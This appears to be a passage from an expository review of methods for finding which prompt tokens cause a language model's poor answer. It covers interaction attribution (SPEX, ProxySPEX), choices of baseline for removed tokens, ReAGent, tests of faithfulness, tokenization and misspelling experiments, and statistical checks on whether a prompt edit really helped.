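If we record the model's output for every way of masking a prompt, we can write the output exactly as a sum with one term for each possible set of words. This is a form of Fourier transform. In both two-token examples, the terms for A alone and B alone are −0.2. The term for the pair is −0.2 for redundancy and 0.2 for conjunction, in each case a quarter of the interaction calculated earlier. With n words there are 2ⁿ terms, far too many to measure. SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero.

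Kang and colleagues find the others by borrowing from the codes that correct errors in digital messages. They choose the masks so that each important set leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, then decode the patterns to identify the sets. For 100 words and sets of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model. That is far fewer than the roughly 75 million different sets of exactly five words, but still a lot for one prompt.

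They judged the result by how well it predicted the model's output under new random masks. On long inputs, it was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score words or sentences one at a time. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important set of three sentences was exactly the set that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to diagnose a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and the user, who was near a lever, might strain a muscle by pulling it. The statement "You should not pull the lever" was therefore true, but GPT-4o mini (2024) answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", along with "pulling" and "lever", acted together against the correct answer. These words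 are typical of the original puzzle, where pulling the lever saves five people, and the researchers suggest that the model may be overfitted to it.

This explanation is plausible, but they don't report testing it by rewording the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "cart" throughout would be a natural first attempt. SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, had already identified both occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words, so a user could have chosen the same edit without knowing about the interaction.

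In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that important interactions tend to be hierarchical, so if three words matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one member from an important set were also important.

ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt, runs the model on each version, and fits decision trees to the outputs. A decision tree predicts the output with a series of yes-or-no tests, here whether a particular word is present, so each path through the tree represents a combination of words. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the trees, and about 200 terms were enough. Its predictions were roughly 15–25% more accurate, depending on the dataset and the number of runs, than those of a method that gives each word a single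 weight. More runs eventually stopped helping that method, because single-word weights can't represent interactions.

The trees do less well when an interaction isn't hierarchical, as in a pure double negative. If one negation reverses the meaning and another restores it, each word's own term is zero and only the pair's term remains. Redundancy and conjunction are hierarchical, since A and B also have terms of their own. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores, and a list of 200 of them gives a user little idea of what to edit.

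### The case for starting with single tokens

The most obvious reason to score tokens one at a time is that it takes fewer runs. For a prompt of 100 tokens, removing each token takes 100 runs, while removing every pair takes 4,950. Testing only pairs of high-scoring tokens would save time but could miss redundant tokens, which have low scores individually. The algorithm of Goethals and colleagues has this weakness when it moves on to pairs, because it tests the least promising pairs last and may run out of time before reaching them.

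A set of tokens is also rarely the only explanation for a poor answer. OLMo's story about Trump and RFK Jr. had five one-word explanations, and the search stopped at five. In a longer prompt, several pairs or triples may work equally well, and the method gives no reason to prefer one that is easy to change over one that is essential to the request. With a single token, the user at least has one definite edit to try and, if the answer improves, knows which change improved it.

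Single words often seem to be enough. The explanations that Goethals and colleagues found for political leaning and toxicity averaged between 1.04 and 1.15 words. This partly reflects the search, which tries single words first and stops after five explanations, so it never reaches pairs if a prompt has five one-word explanations. But the search could only stop early because single words worked so often. When the units were sentences, explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences, so long prompts that make the same point repeatedly seem to need joint edits more often.

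A single-token scan is a sound first step when the user only needs an edit that works and the prompt is short enough to run once per token. If removing a token makes the bad answer much less probable, it doesn't matter for the repair whether that token acts alone or together with others. The scan is misleading when used to rule tokens out, because a token that contributes to the bad answer can still score zero if another token has the same effect.

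In one extra run, the user can remove the few highest-scoring tokens together and compare the drop in the bad answer's probability with the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. A larger joint drop suggests redundancy, and a smaller one suggests conjunction. If no token scores highly, the user can remove every mention of the same thing at once, such as both references to French, or remove whole sentences and then look more closely at the sentences that matter.

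If that fails too, the cause may not be in the prompt. Goethals and colleagues point out that finding no explanation can be informative, since some models lean politically in one direction whatever the user writes. But it is only safe to conclude that the cause is outside the prompt if the search covered the redundant sets before its time ran out.

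## What should stand in for a removed token

A perturbation-based importance score compares the model's response to the user's prompt with its response to a version missing one or more tokens. The score therefore depends on what, if anything, replaces those tokens, and researchers have disagreed for years about what to use.

### One word, four stand-ins

Suppose a user writes "Put the results in a list with one line per country", and the model opens its answer with a dash, which had a probability of 0.40. The table shows four ways to measure how much the dash depended on "list". The probabilities are invented, and each score is the logarithm of the ratio of 0.40 to the probability in that row. The last row uses the candidates and weights from the earlier example.

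| What happens to "list" | What the model reads | Probability of the dash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Put the results in a with one line per country | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Mask it | Put the results in a ____ with one line per country | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Insert another model's guess | Put the results in a table with one line per country | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| Average over the model's own guesses | Versions with "list", "table" and "chart", weighted by fit | 0.128 | 1.14 |

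Deleting the word shows what the model would do if the user had left it out. That is a realistic comparison for "please" or a whole sentence, but hardly anyone would send this prompt without the noun. The model may treat the gap as a typing error and guess from "one line per country" that the user wants a list, which would explain a low score.

Masking a token shows what the model does when something is there but unreadable. This is a good substitute for missing information only if the model has learned to treat the mask as a sign that information is missing. BERT learned this in training, but most generative models have no mask token, so Goethals and colleagues used underscores and Liang and colleagues used an end-of-text marker. A model might treat underscores as blanks to fill in and answer with a single word. The high score would then come partly from the underscores and partly from the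 loss of "list".

Replacing the token with another model's guess shows the effect of one particular rewording. This is closest to what a user does when editing a prompt, but the result depends on the guess. If the other model had guessed "list", the score would have been zero.

Averaging over the model's guesses shows how much it mattered that the user chose this word over another plausible one. The average includes "list" itself, with a weight of 0.303, which pulls the score towards zero.

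Another option is to leave the prompt alone and remove the token's contribution inside the model. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the model's final internal representation into one part per input token, so they can remove one part and recalculate the next-token probabilities. This needs only one run of the model and no stand-in. But everything else in the calculation comes from a run in which the model processed the token, so, as with relevance propagation, the result may differ from the model's output for another prompt.

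### From unknown features to plausible words

The idea of averaging came from work on classifiers. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) traces it to prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008. This method compares a classifier's prediction with the one it would make if a single input feature, such as a word or a pixel, were unknown.

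Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko suggested three ways to find what a classifier would predict without a given feature. The first is to mark the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to train a new classifier without it, which takes too long for inputs with thousands of features. The third is to average the predictions over all the values the feature could have. To simplify the average, they weighted each value by how common it is overall, regardless of the rest of the input. In a text, "the" would then get a large weight in every position, even after "in a".

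Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers, but took the weights from the surrounding pixels. They found that the old weights had made pixels look important even when their neighbours made them easy to predict. With the new weights, a pixel looks important only if it affects the prediction and is hard to guess from its surroundings. They considered this an improvement, because a pixel that is easy to guess is redundant. Other researchers later saw the same property as a serious flaw in scores for words.

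Many researchers used a simpler technique called occlusion, which covers or erases part of the input and measures how the output changes. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that the remaining input may no longer make sense, especially if it is text.

Two groups argued in 2020 that this makes the scores misleading. In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma with a padding symbol, which lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" left the probability at 0.977, so the comma looked important mainly because the classifier had trouble with the padding symbol. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had labelled neutral scored 0.175 on average with padding, but only 0.053 with input marginalisation, which averages over BERT's guesses.

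*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes how removing words could distort a whole set of scores, using the example of a classifier that labels any ungrammatical sentence negative. The classifier correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but removing almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and the label negative, so almost every word seems to matter. Removing a word from a negative review would leave the label negative, so no word would seem to matter.

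Like Kim and colleagues, they used BERT to generate replacements and averaged the results. One negative review in their data reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" had little effect, presumably because "condescending" was still there. But replacing it with many of BERT's words, such as "warm" and "beautiful", made the classifier label the review positive, so "forced" got a high score.

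This example also shows a weakness of replacement, which is that it may give the model new information. "Beautiful" removes a criticism but also adds praise, and the score combines the two effects. Deletion has a different weakness, since it may leave odd text that the model handles poorly.

The choice made a large difference. Harbecke and Alt's scores from replacement correlated with those from deletion at 0.60 when the classifier judged whether one sentence implied another, and at 0.52 for film reviews. The correlation was only 0.25 when it judged whether a sentence was grammatical, where deleting a word can change the correct answer. These figures don't show which method is better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledged that there was no general way to evaluate explanations.

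### Why unfamiliar text matters

If a model's output changes when someone deletes a word, the deletion caused the change, even if the remaining text is odd. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this but argue that people expect a word's importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data.

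Suppose someone trains a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Each score compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for the mask. Because the training data contained no masks, the output for the mask depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers that training started from. A second classifier, trained on the same data from a different random start, could be equally accurate and still give different scores.

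Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and used the loss of accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the text had become. Inserting the mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method in one comparison. Averaging over plausible replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse.

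This result is compatible with the main argument for averaging, that it keeps the text natural, because natural text can still lower accuracy. If BERT has to fill in half of a film review, it may produce a fluent review with the opposite opinion. The classifier may then label the new text correctly but be marked wrong against the original label. The experiment is therefore better evidence that replacements change the meaning than that they produce unfamiliar text.

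To fix this, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. The classifiers lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary texts, and the choice among the tested removal methods then made little difference. This is little help to someone with a poor answer from an existing chat model, because they can't retrain the model. Large generative models may handle deleted words better than small classifiers do, because their training texts contain typing errors and missing words, but these experiments didn't test that.

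### Testing replacement against deletion

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested whether input marginalisation works better than deletion, as Kim and colleagues had concluded. Kim and colleagues had compared input marginalisation with replacing the word by padding or by a symbol for unknown words, but not with deleting it.

Their evidence included a test that removes the highest-scoring words one at a time, until a fifth of the text is gone, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the scores are good, confidence falls quickly, so a lower average confidence is better. Kim and colleagues had replaced the removed words with BERT's suggestions in this test too. Pham and colleagues ran the test with replacement and again with deletion, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences.

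| Texts | What the test does to the words | Scores from input marginalisation | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method won when the test removed words the same way the method did, so Kim and colleagues' result doesn't show that replacement gives better scores in general.

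Pham and colleagues then ran tests without this bias. In one, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of words from every film review, including the training data, and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with scores from deletion and to 76.2% with scores from input marginalisation, so the words chosen using deletion were slightly more informative. Removing random words lowered accuracy only to 89.2%. When they removed more words or replaced them instead, the two methods did about equally well. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar text, but it shows which words are informative for a new classifier, and the original may have used different ones.

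Pham and colleagues also found that input marginalisation assigns almost no importance to predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT can predict "hot", "air" or "balloons" almost perfectly from the other two, so their scores are close to zero. The scores stayed close to zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer three times, although a good explanation should change when the model does. The problem affects many words, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

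Shilpika and colleagues' attribution score has the same property, but they also report contextual entropy, which identifies such words and which input marginalisation does not provide.

Pham and colleagues found that replacing words instead of deleting them helped when many were removed at once. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so a more natural replacement could prevent little damage. LIME, which estimates importance from many randomly reduced versions of a text, deletes about half of the words at a time, and this lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled the gaps, LIME's scores did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though they didn't agree better with the words that people had marked as important.

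This suggests that deleting a single word from a long prompt is reasonable, but a search that removes large parts of the prompt has more reason to use plausible replacements. However, the evidence comes from BERT classifiers, and deleting a word may have more effect on a model that continues the text than on one that only labels it.

### Replacement in generative models

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted replacement to models that write text. Their method explains one output token at a time. One of their prompts mentions arriving in Tennessee and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,", which the model continues with "Nashville". ReAGent finds the words behind "Nashville" as follows:

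1. Give every token in the prompt a random importance score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's suggestions.
3. Measure how far the probability of "Nashville" falls.
4. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower all the others. If it rises, do the reverse.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if "Nashville" is still among the model's three most probable tokens, and otherwise go back to step 2.

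The size of each adjustment depends on the change in probability. If the probability of "Nashville" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the difference d is 0.6. The replaced tokens gain ln((1 + d) / (1 − d)), which is ln(1.6 / 0.4) or 1.39, and all the others lose 1.39. A harmless word also gains if it is replaced along with "Tennessee", but more often it is outside the replaced set and loses. Over many rounds, "Tennessee" rises above the rest. Replacing several tokens at once can also help the method find words that act together.

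A softmax then makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1, so ReAGent can't give a word a negative score to show that it counted against the output.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Their test blanks out parts of each token's embedding, removing more from more important tokens, and measures how much the next-token distribution changes. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. This result is fairly convincing because ReAGent replaces tokens and the test doesn't, so a shared perturbation method couldn't have given ReAGent an advantage. But the models weren't trained on partly blank embeddings either, so the test still has the problem of unfamiliar input.

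They also tried ReAGent with random words instead of RoBERTa's suggestions. Random words did better on all six models when the test blanked out the important tokens, and on four of the six when it blanked out the unimportant ones, though some of these differences were tiny. If natural text were essential, random words should have done worse. Part of their advantage may come from averaging over more trials, since the runs with random words took thousands of rounds, compared with between 108 and 364 on average for RoBERTa. In this experiment, plausible replacements saved time but didn't clearly make the scores more faithful.

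### A chat model's probabilities for the prompt

The Argonne score takes its weights from the model under study instead of RoBERTa, so its meaning depends on how well that model predicts prompt text. It is reasonable to assume that a model such as gpt2 does this well, because it learned to predict every token of its training texts. The assumption is less secure for the five models that were also trained to follow instructions.

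In this later training, called fine-tuning, developers often calculate the loss (the error that training reduces) only on the response. But fine-tuning still changes the model's parameters, so it may also change how the model predicts user text.

Hase and colleagues' argument about the mask symbol applies here, particularly to the first words of a message in a chat template. The marker that opens the user's turn is usually absent from the texts used in earlier training. If fine-tuning also calculated no loss on the user's words, the model never learned what follows that marker. Its probabilities for the first word may then be partly an accident of training. Further into the message, the model can rely on more ordinary text, which it learned to continue before fine-tuning.

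Shilpika and colleagues seem to have left out the template. Doing so avoids the marker, but the scores may not apply to an ordinary chat.

Errors in the weights can change the score a lot. In the example with the dash, "list" had a weight of 0.303 and a score of 1.14. If fine-tuning had lowered its weight to 0.1, the average probability of the dash would be 0.049 and the score 2.10. If it had raised the weight to 0.6, the average would be 0.244 and the score 0.49. The model's response to each of the words "list", "table" and "chart" would be the same in all three cases.

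One could check the weights against real messages. If a model gives its leading candidates a weight of 0.3 on average, those candidates should be the words users wrote about 30% of the time. One could also measure how much the weights for the same prompt differ between the two OLMo models, which are the same model with and without instruction training. Shilpika and colleagues report neither check.

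If a chat model's weights were poor, one could take them from the version without instruction training and use the chat model only for the probability of the response. The score would then lose the advantage of not needing a second model.

### Testing the Argonne score

Shilpika and colleagues tested whether their scores were faithful in four ways. All four measure how far the log-probability of the fixed response drops when the prompt changes:

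- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop after removing the k highest-scoring tokens, where the tester chooses k. A large drop is good, because it means the response needed those tokens.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop after removing everything except those k tokens. A small drop is good, because it means they were nearly enough by themselves.
- **The deletion curve** shows the drop as one removes more and more tokens, starting with the highest score. A higher average drop is better.
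- **Infidelity** measures how well the scores predict the effect of random changes. One perturbs random tokens, adds up their scores and compares the total with the actual drop. The result is the average squared error over many trials, so lower is better.

For example, if two perturbed tokens have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted drop is 2.5. If the actual drop is 1.5, the squared error is 1.

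Infidelity depends on the size of the scores, while the other three tests use only their order. This may favour the attribution score, which is itself a difference in log-probability. ReAGent's scores add up to 1, so without rescaling they can't predict a drop larger than 1, even if they rank the tokens perfectly. Shilpika and colleagues don't mention any rescaling.

They compared the attribution score with five other methods: ReAGent, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input, and a gradient-based version of SHAP. The comparison covered the seven prompts and every model except the two OLMo models, though they couldn't run ReAGent on Llama. They say the attribution score did better than the other methods, or nearly as well, in most cases.

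This claim is cautious, and the evidence for it is limited. The results appear only in plots, and seven short prompts are too few to establish small differences between methods. "Better or close" would also be true if a much faster method, such as occlusion, did just as well.

The deletion curve has another problem. Shilpika and colleagues replaced the removed tokens instead of deleting them, and the attribution score also measures the effect of replacing tokens. This gives the score an advantage in the test, and the same kind of match misled Kim and colleagues. ReAGent shares the advantage, but the other methods in the comparison may not. Pham and colleagues argue that the same bias can affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Repeating the tests with deletion and with a mask would show how much the bias matters here and whether the attribution score keeps its rank.

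### Recent work on the tests themselves

Later studies suggest that this bias is part of a wider problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. This applies to deletion curves and to insertion curves, which start without the inputs and add them back in order of importance. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore evaluates each method with two perturbations. It also tests the best methods by finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, much as Tan and colleagues counted how many tokens they had to mask.

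The test that Zhao and Shan used has a different weakness, which is that the scores determine how much of each embedding it blanks out. It can therefore remove different amounts of information for two methods that rank the tokens identically. If one method gives two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.1, the test blanks out far more of the prompt for the first method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise methods unfairly and corrects for the expected loss of information. Such a correction might shrink or widen ReAGent's lead.

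Some methods pass certain tests by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the scores add up to the total change in the model's output. A method like DeltaTrace, which divides that total among the tokens, will always pass, even if it credits the wrong ones.

Even without any bias of this kind, the tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how different measures of faithfulness can give better scores to opposite explanations of the same output. For example, if a prompt asks for French twice, either mention may be enough to get a French answer. An explanation that names only one of them then scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing that mention changes nothing. An explanation that names a less important word with no duplicate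 could score worse on sufficiency but better on comprehensiveness.

Someone diagnosing a single prompt can guard against the worst of these problems by scoring each suspicious token twice, once after deleting it and once after replacing it with a plausible alternative. If the token scores highly both ways, the result is less likely to come from the choice of stand-in. If it scores highly only when deleted, the cause may be the broken sentence left behind. If it scores highly only when replaced, the new word's own meaning may have changed the answer, and trying several replacements should show whether the effect depends on that word.

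## Whether a successful rewording confirms the diagnosis

If the answer improves after a user rewords a high-scoring token, that shows the edit helped, but not that the token caused the bad answer, because other edits might have worked just as well. The non-word "Passentence" repaired the Cassini prompt as well as "Sentence" did. In Tan and colleagues' masking test, even the weaker gradient method nearly always changed the wrong prediction.

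People also tend to investigate a prompt because its answer was unusually bad. If most of the answers the model could have given are better than this one, almost any change that produces a new answer will look like a fix.

### What an edit changes besides the word

Changing "list" to "bulleted list" specifies the format more precisely, but it also lengthens the prompt and shifts every later token. Changing a word's spelling or capitalisation may split it into different tokens. Any of these side effects could alter the answer.

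The way a prompt is split into tokens can affect a model's answer even if the text stays the same. The program that does this, the tokenizer, always splits a given text in the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "probable" can also be split into "prob" and "able". Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2 7B prompts with identical wording but different splits, using greedy decoding. The answers to programming and mathematics problems varied, and some splits led to correct solutions where the usual one failed.

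Someone who runs a model locally can test the original prompt with its text split into tokens in different ways, as a control. If several of these splits produce a good answer, the poor answer was fragile, and a success after rewording is only weak evidence that the changed word caused it. The control is imperfect because unusual splits can make a prompt harder for the model to process.

### A test that could refute the diagnosis

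A sound test starts with a prediction that could be wrong. Before editing the prompt, the user should write down the suspected cause, the replacements to try, what counts as a failure and how many answers to collect. Otherwise it's easy to stop at the first good answer and explain it afterwards.

The bank balance that made GPT-4o give the wrong height for Mount Bartle Frere had three possible explanations. They predict different results:

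| Change to the remark | If 1,622 was the cause | If any four-digit number would do | If any odd remark would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Right height | Right height | Right height |
| Change "$1,622" to "$1,750" | Right height | Wrong height | Wrong height |
| Change it to "There is money in my bank account" | Right height | Right height | Wrong height |

Removing the remark can't separate the explanations, but the other two edits can.

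The user should also make control edits to low-scoring tokens, such as changing "my" to "our". If the scores are right, the model should still give the wrong height. The control needs to be the same kind of change as the real edit. If one edit replaces a number and the other deletes a whole clause, a difference in the results could come from where the edit was made or how it was made.

Testing several rewordings of the same idea reduces the risk of relying on one that happens to work for another reason. If the model gives the right height with $1,750, $2,080 and $1,499, removing 1,622 probably fixed the answer. If only $1,750 works, something about that number may have helped.

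Finally, the user can try new prompts with the same feature, such as questions about other mountains whose official heights have changed, each preceded by a remark containing the old figure. If the old figures make wrong answers more likely in these prompts too, the diagnosis applies beyond the original prompt. If they don't, the diagnosis may still be right about that prompt, but it doesn't provide a general rule for writing better ones.

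### How many answers to compare

Suppose a user samples 20 answers to a prompt and 14 are bad. After an edit, 6 of 20 are bad. Fisher's exact test calculates how often such an uneven result would occur if the edit made no difference. In that case, the 20 bad answers would be spread at random over the 40 answers. The probability that exactly 14 of them fall in the first group is:

C(20, 14) × C(20, 6) / C(40, 20) = 0.0109

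Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities of more uneven splits gives 0.0128, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this. The result, called the p-value, is about 0.026, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the improvement would count as statistically significant.

A significant result is weaker evidence if the user tried ten edits and reported the best. With a 5% chance of a false success each time, ten independent tests of useless edits would produce at least one false success about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005, so a p-value of 0.026 no longer passes. With 20 answers per prompt, bad answers would have to fall from 14 to 4 for the edit to pass.

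It is often better to use the ten edits only to find the one that works best, then test that edit on new answers. If bad answers again fall from 14 to 6, the p-value of 0.026 meets the usual 0.05 threshold because it now comes from a single planned comparison.

If the user also changes a low-scoring token as a control, the two edited prompts should be compared with each other. Suppose changing the high-scoring token reduces the bad answers from 14 to 6, and changing the low-scoring token reduces them from 14 to 9, which has a p-value of 0.20. The difference between 6 and 9 has a p-value of 0.51, so the user can't conclude that the high-scoring token matters and the low-scoring one doesn't. If the true failure rates were 30% and 45%, the user would need about 160 answers to each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

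These tests cover only one prompt, however many answers the user collects. To find out whether the same edit helps elsewhere, the user has to try it on other prompts and count how many get better answers. Suppose that, of 30 new prompts, nine get a better answer, two get a worse one and 19 show no change. If better and worse answers were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur 6.5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not yet strong evidence.

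### Repeated runs under greedy decoding

Repeated runs are still useful with greedy decoding, because the rounding differences described earlier can shift the log-probabilities and change an answer. A commercial provider may also process a request together with a varying number of other people's requests, which can affect the rounding.

A tiny shift in probabilities changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost equally probable, but a long answer offers many chances for that. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, a 500-token answer would change somewhere in about 39% of runs. Every later token depends on the changed one, so the rest of the answer can diverge. The difference between one greedy answer before an edit and one after it may therefore come from this variation rather than the edit. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how large the variation is.

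When greedy decoding works as intended, a prompt gives the same answer every time, so repeated runs can make the evidence for a diagnosis look stronger than it is. Suppose the original prompt gives the same bad answer 20 times and the edited prompt gives the same good answer 20 times. Fisher's exact test would return a p-value of about 0.00000000001, but the user has compared only two texts. The 40 runs establish that the two prompts give different answers; they don't explain why. Sampling at a moderate temperature would show how likely the model is to give each answer, and trying several rewordings would show whether the improvement depends on one particular phrase.

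### Misspelled prompts, where the cause is known

Researchers can test the logic of a repair more directly by damaging a good prompt themselves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words in each prompt. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which add tokens without altering any word. The table shows the share of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark that four open models answered correctly:

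| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

When the researchers restored the original tokens of the misspelled words, accuracy returned to its clean level in all four models. They acknowledge that this had to happen, since the restored prompt is identical to the clean one. The result confirms that the misspellings caused the loss, but it can't show which feature of them was responsible.

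Zhu and colleagues argue that misspellings do harm by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, not by making the prompt longer. To test this, they added neutral words to 500 problems until the prompts were as long as those with keyboard errors. Llama answered 69.4% of the clean prompts correctly, 66.2% of those with extra words, and 64.2% of those with keyboard errors. The two-point gap between the last two could be chance, and prompts with swapped letters did better than both, at 68.2%, so this control gives the explanation little support. A larger analysis of 4,160 answers supports it better, because models failed more often when misspellings broke up more of the text, even after allowing for length.

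Another of their experiments is a good model for a control edit. They took math problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, then swapped letters either in the text needed for the solution or in an irrelevant passage of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 percentage points when the swaps were in the needed text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant passage. The kind and amount of damage were the same, so the difference must come from where the letters were swapped.

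Numbers seem especially vulnerable to letter-swapping. Among problems the models solved with a clean prompt, 77% of the answers became wrong when the swapping hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which is also a valid number but changes the problem. Some of the loss on mathematics may therefore come from changed questions, which no model could be expected to answer as intended.

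Knowing the cause of a poor answer didn't make it easy to fix. Zhu and colleagues built a detector that looks for rare, improbable and broken-up words, and a corrector that replaces them with similar words from a vocabulary. The detector found the damaged words fairly reliably, with an F1 score of 0.77–0.81 (1 would mean it found all of them with no false alarms). The corrector restored the original word 67–70% of the time. But the models' accuracy didn't improve significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and fell significantly in one. A wrong correction can do more harm than a misspelling, because it reads naturally and changes the meaning.

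A failed rewording is weak evidence against a diagnosis, because the user may have found the word at fault but replaced it with another bad one, or repaired only part of the damage. Zhu and colleagues show the effect of partial repair inside the model. Misspellings changed both the tokens' embeddings and the attention pattern. On Llama, restoring the embeddings recovered 56% of the lost accuracy and restoring both recovered 71%, but restoring the attention pattern alone lowered accuracy further. If the researchers had tried only the attention pattern, they might have concluded that it was irrelevant.

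### Better answers and easier marking

Some repairs and failures come from how the answers are marked. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama to correct misspelled prompts before answering them, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions fell from 73% to 13%. They attribute the drop to the model rewriting passages that the questions depended on. But a model guessing without the relevant information should still be right about half the time. A score of 13% suggests that many responses contained nothing the marking procedure could recognise as yes or no.

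In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that such marking problems account for much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Strict matching often rejected correct answers because their wording differed from the reference answer, and scores based on the log-probabilities of fixed answer options also varied with the template. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the differences between templates shrank substantially.

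Suppose a model names the right city in all 20 of its answers, but eight times it writes "Paris, France" where the marking key has "Paris". Strict matching marks only 12 answers correct. Adding "Reply with the city only" to the prompt raises the score to 20, a gain of 40 percentage points, though the model's choice of city hasn't changed. The new format is a real improvement if another program has to read the answer, but the higher score isn't evidence that a word in the original prompt led the model to the wrong city.

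Differences in marking can't explain every case of prompt sensitivity. The bank balance in the prompt changed the height that GPT-4o gave, and Liu and Chu measured sensitivity directly in log-probabilities, without marking any answers. A judge model can also be sensitive to wording. For a single diagnosis, the safest approach is to decide beforehand what content counts as a failure and have someone mark the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

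### Case studies with Sequence Salience

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built by Google researchers for the whole cycle of scoring a prompt's text, editing the prompt and running the model again. The user selects part of an answer and sees a heatmap of the text before it. The scores come from gradients, and the user can add them up by word, sentence or paragraph. The researchers say that most such methods don't causally predict a model's behaviour but can still direct users to text that is probably important.

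In one case study, a developer used Gemma, a small open model, to recommend dishes. The prompt contained three worked examples. In one, the diner disliked onions and, according to the analysis, onion soup contained them, but the recommendation was still "You have to try it." Gemma then recommended quiche Lorraine to a new diner who couldn't eat eggs. The heatmap highlighted the analysis of the onion soup, and the example's wrong recommendation was on the next line. After the developer corrected that line, Gemma gave a suitable answer.

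The scores helped to find the faulty example, although they highlighted the line before the mistake, and a careful proofreader would have found the mistake too. It's less clear why the correction worked. It removed a contradiction, but it also gave Gemma its only example of advising against a dish, because all three examples originally ended in a positive recommendation. Running two other prompts on several diners would show which change mattered. One would delete the onion soup example, which removes the contradiction without adding a negative recommendation. The other would leave that example as it was and add a correct negative one, so the contradiction would remain.

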